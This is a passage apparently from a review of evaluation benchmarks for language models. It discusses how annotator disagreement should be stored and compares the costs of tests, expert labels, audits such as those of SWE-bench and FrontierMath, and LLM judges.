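These methods all produce a single label. The alternative is to publish how the annotators split. Factcheck-Bench gives the label "false" to the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s. Huang and colleagues think it should have no true-or-false label, because "remarkable" is a matter of opinion. If five annotators split three to two on such a claim, a single label would make it look as certain as a claim on which all five agreed. A detector that reported 60% confidence in the majority label would then appear badly underconfident, even though its confidence matched the share of annotators who chose that label.

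Models also disagree more often on items that divide human annotators. The two best models in Seo and colleagues' comparison gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Deleting the ambiguous items makes a benchmark cleaner, but it then no longer tests how a detector handles such claims, which will certainly occur in practice.

One argument for publishing a single verdict is that many disagreements have nothing to do with opinion. If two annotators know that a treaty dates from 1957 and a third misreads the page, publishing a two-to-one split makes the mistake look like a legitimate opinion. People who use a fact-checker usually want to know whether a claim is true, not how annotators voted. Three annotators also give a very imprecise estimate of how annotators in general would split. Even if 90% of all possible annotators would give a claim the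 same label, three chosen at random would disagree among themselves 27% of the time.

Whether a benchmark stores one verdict or every individual judgement should therefore depend on why the annotators disagreed. If the cause was a slip or missing evidence, they can settle the disagreement by comparing their reasons, and the benchmark can store one verdict without losing information. If the claim still has two fair readings after that, a single verdict records which reading the annotators happened to prefer. It is better to label such claims as ambiguous, keep the individual judgements, and report a detector's results on them separately.

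## What the labels cost

Extra annotators, adjudicators and audits improve labels but cost money. When that money is spent also depends on the kind of label. A test suite or an answer key is expensive to write, but can then grade each new model for very little. Human labelling of claims needs less preparation, but each label applies only to the text it was made for, so a team must pay for new labels for each new output.

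### Fixed cost and cost per output

Both cases fit the same formula:

total cost = fixed cost + cost per output × number of outputs

Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming tasks. Writing and checking the tests costs $200 per task, or $100,000 in all, and running them on one program costs 5 cents. Alternatively, experts could read each program for $20, after $5,000 of preparation for guidelines and training. With these invented prices and one attempt per task, the totals are:

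| Models graded | Outputs | Tests | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $100,025 | $15,000 |
| 5 | 2,500 | $100,125 | $55,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | $100,250 | $105,000 |
| 50 | 25,000 | $101,250 | $505,000 |

Dividing the difference in fixed costs by the difference in cost per output gives the number of outputs at which the two totals are equal. Here that is $95,000 / $19.95, or about 4,760 outputs, so the tests become cheaper with the tenth model, or with the third if every model makes four attempts at each task. If a human label costs only $4, the tests don't become cheaper until the 49th model, and the benchmark may be obsolete by then.

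The calculation assumes that both graders are equally accurate, but earlier audits give little reason to expect this. It also assumes that someone pays for the tests. SWE-bench kept its fixed cost low by using tests that developers had already written. Much of the expense came later, when other people had to review the tests.

Human labels can be reused only for testing error detectors, because the labelled outputs stay the same and a new detector needs no new labels. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers then used those labels to test detectors based on 12 models. But the responses become outdated, and a detector that finds GPT-4's mistakes may miss those of a current model.

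### Prices for human labels

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to label the FActScore biographies in 2023, which came to $4 per biography. Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims, so labelling a claim cost about 10 to 15 cents. When the team later scored 6,500 biographies from 13 models automatically, it estimated that human labels would have cost $26,000.

In 2024, Chiang and Lee paid $2 per biography, each with 21 claims on average, which is again about 10 cents per claim. Their annotators took 3 to 5 minutes per biography, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim, and so earned $24 to $40 an hour. They could work this fast partly because they didn't have to write the claims or find the relevant Wikipedia pages themselves, but that is still little time for a careful check. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 74% to 85% of the claims, depending on the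 model.

Specialist labels cost far more. Huang and colleagues report that a single hard claim in a research report can take hours to check. Their 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, including the later rounds of challenges. The outside experts earned about $30 an hour on average. If everyone had been paid at that rate, each claim would have cost about $13 to label, roughly a hundred times as much as a claim in a biography.

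The cost of labels depends as much on the annotators' hourly rate as on the hours they work. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of the quality of legal work in 242 hours. The paper values this time at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 for the other annotators. Those figures imply that about 21 hours at the higher rate account for 43% of the total. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, on tasks that can take several hours each.

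| Study | Item labelled | Average time per item | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, 2023 | Claim in a biography | Not reported | 10 to 15 cents |
| Chiang and Lee, 2024 | Claim in a biography | 9 to 14 seconds | About 10 cents |
| Kamoi and colleagues, 2024 | Whole response | 6 minutes | Not reported |
| *JudgmentBench*, 2026 | Piece of legal work | About 5 minutes | About $16 |
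| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Sentence in a research report | About 25 minutes | About $13 |

### Paying mathematicians once or every time

Pay for expert-written mathematics problems is only partly public. In 2025, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. If all 50 original Tier 4 problems earned the reward, the total was $375,000. Thirty mathematicians also met for a weekend to finish the set and found ten problems that the model could not solve, which is six person-days per problem.

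The only estimate of the whole benchmark's cost comes from an outsider, a commenter called flying buttress on the forum LessWrong, who put it at $400,000 to $2 million based on Epoch AI job adverts that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, but the benchmark had 350, so the upper end is probably too high for the payments it covers.

The program that checks the answers can be a large part of the fixed cost. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of problems that nobody has solved, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The benchmark's main expense is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and write these programs. Pay usually depends on how complex the checking program is, according to a call for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education project.

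Once such a program exists, grading another model takes almost no extra work. First Proof, which grades written proofs, needs referees to mark each new solution. In June 2026, its 30 referees met for two days to mark 39 solutions. If all of them worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time, and a fifth AI system with ten more solutions would have needed another 15 days or so of expert time. The referees received what Abouzaid and colleagues describe as modest research funding. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

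Some benchmarks are expensive both to create and to grade. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that producing those tasks cost more than $500,000, or about $380 each. Trained reviewers then grade the models' work, so each new model adds to the cost. Wan and colleagues produced their own prompts, most of them synthetic, for under $1,000 and used an LLM judge, but they concede that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality.

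### Thousands of code reviews

The reviews behind the SWE-bench audits are easy to count, because OpenAI published the number of tasks and the number of reviewers for each.

| Review | Tasks | Reviewers per task | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| Audit of Verified, February 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 |
| Audit of Pro, July 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

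That makes at least 7,355 reviews. OpenAI's three reports give neither the reviewers' pay nor their hours. If each review took half an hour and reviewers earned $100 an hour, both of which are guesses, the total would be about $370,000. That total leaves out the second team that rechecked reported faults in the February audit, the researcher who made the final decisions in the July audit, and the 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers labelled in 2024 to test applicants for the reviewing work.

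Strict rules also made each usable task more expensive in the 2024 screening. One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI collected about 5,000 reviews to publish 500 tasks, or about ten reviews per published task.

### Second labels and discarded work

Having a second annotator label every item doubles the labelling cost, so many teams do this for only part of the data. Min and colleagues had two people label 10% of the biographies, as did Chiang and Lee. This adds about 10% to the cost and measures how often the annotators agree, but it leaves mistakes in the other 90% uncorrected.

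Labelling every item twice catches more errors. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, two annotators independently judged each of 3,695 items, and a third settled disagreements. If the first two disagreed on 20% of the items, this procedure would need an average of 2.2 judgements per item, and the third judgements may well take longest because they deal with the hardest cases.

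Unreliable annotators add a less visible cost. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the team had to discard unreliable workers' answers, which raised the price to $93 per 100 usable examples, compared with $69 for local students. If all the crowdworkers' correct answers are counted, including those in the discarded work, the crowdworkers cost $60 per 100 correct labels and the students $85. This second comparison is of little use to benchmark builders, who do not know which of the crowdworkers' answers are correct.

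Later audits can take less time than the original labelling. For the test set of Huang and colleagues' benchmark, specialists first labelled 621 claims, then reviewed 361, 247 and 182 of them in three rounds of challenges. Together, those rounds added 53% to the time spent on the first labels. By the last round, the specialists spent less than a third as long on each claim as they had at the start, because they already knew the reports and the evidence.

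The team also used its records to simulate reviewing only a random share of the disputes. Reviewing three quarters of them in every round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5% on the hidden test claims, compared with 90.9% for reviewing them all. Reviewing only a quarter would have given 76.2%. A team with little money can therefore skip some disputes with little loss of accuracy, but skipping most of them would lower accuracy considerably.

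### How large a sample to check

A team that only needs to know how many labels are wrong can have experts check a random sample. If a share p of the n sampled labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 labels with an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%. The table also shows the cost, assuming $20 per check.

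| Labels checked | Margin at a 10% error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 8.3 points | $1,000 |
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | $2,000 |
| 400 | ± 2.9 points | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points | $20,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The size of the benchmark hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 100 checks are about as informative for 5,000 labels as for 500,000. Wan and colleagues checked 50 of the user prompts that their software had matched to work activities and estimated the software's precision at 91%, which has a margin of error of about 8 points.

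The formula fails when errors are very rare. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The formula also assumes that items are independent. Mistakes cluster within biographies, so a hundred claims from four biographies are less informative than a hundred claims each from a different biography.

Random sampling is also a bad way to find the most serious errors. A research report can contain hundreds of claims, so Huang and colleagues had specialists label mainly the important and risky ones. This uses the specialists' expensive time where it is most useful, but the error rate among those claims is not an estimate for the whole report. Neither kind of sample corrects the labels that weren't checked. That may be acceptable for a model's overall score, which can be corrected using a known error rate, but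 a test of an error detector needs the individual labels to be right.

### What LLM judges cost

LLM judges have made simple checks very cheap per output. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling a short example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model run on the team's own computers, and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers together cost 41 pence per example, so the most expensive model saved little.

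Checks that involve searching cost more. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured the cost of three automatic methods. The last column estimates the price of using each one on the 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to label by hand.

| Method | Cost per response | Time per response | 6,500 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | $0.021 | 40 seconds | About $140 |
| BAFE | $0.067 | 7 minutes | About $440 |
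| SAFE | $0.493 | 29 minutes | About $3,200 |

An agent that reads whole papers costs even more. Huang and colleagues' checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together reduced this to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. The LLM judge in *DRBench Pro* cost only 27 cents per report, or $629 for all 2,304. It was this cheap because it compared each report with prewritten criteria, which shifted much of the expense to the fixed cost.

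Each of these teams still needed human judgements. Zhao and colleagues needed 2,358 human labels before they could tell which method was best. The human check in *DRBench Pro* took ten annotators with doctoral-level expertise and covered only 12 of the 2,304 reports. Checking all of them the same way would have taken about 1.4 million first judgements, so the judge saves a lot of work, but the evidence for its reliability comes from a very small sample.

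People also check the findings of agents that look for faulty tasks. OpenAI thinks these agents reveal problems that were once too expensive to find, but a researcher made the final decision on every flagged task in SWE-bench Pro. After its AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, Epoch AI held back new scores until people had gone through the problems thoroughly. People in these audits now judge the suspicious tasks instead of reading every task, which costs less but misses faults that no model flags.

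### Who pays for a cheap label

A benchmark's builder saves money by skipping a review, but its users bear most of the consequences. Suppose the builder saves $50,000, and 100 teams then spend $2,000 each on running their models. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, the teams have spent $60,000 in total on tasks whose labels they can't trust.

Wrong decisions can do more harm than the wasted runs. By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, some developers had presumably acted on it. OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks from its models. A test that rejects correct programs can make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

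The organisation that pays for the labels may also have an interest in the scores. OpenAI commissioned and owns the FrontierMath problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know the details of the arrangement. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI only if they come without conditions, and none of that money goes to its editors or directors. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs for its benchmark of unsolved problems and uses the income to add more problems, so users share the fixed cost.

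How much work a correction creates for these users depends on what was wrong. If only a target answer changes, anyone who kept the models' responses can regrade them with little effort. If the wording of a problem changes, every model has to attempt it again, because the old responses answered a different question. If an older model is no longer available, its score cannot be corrected.
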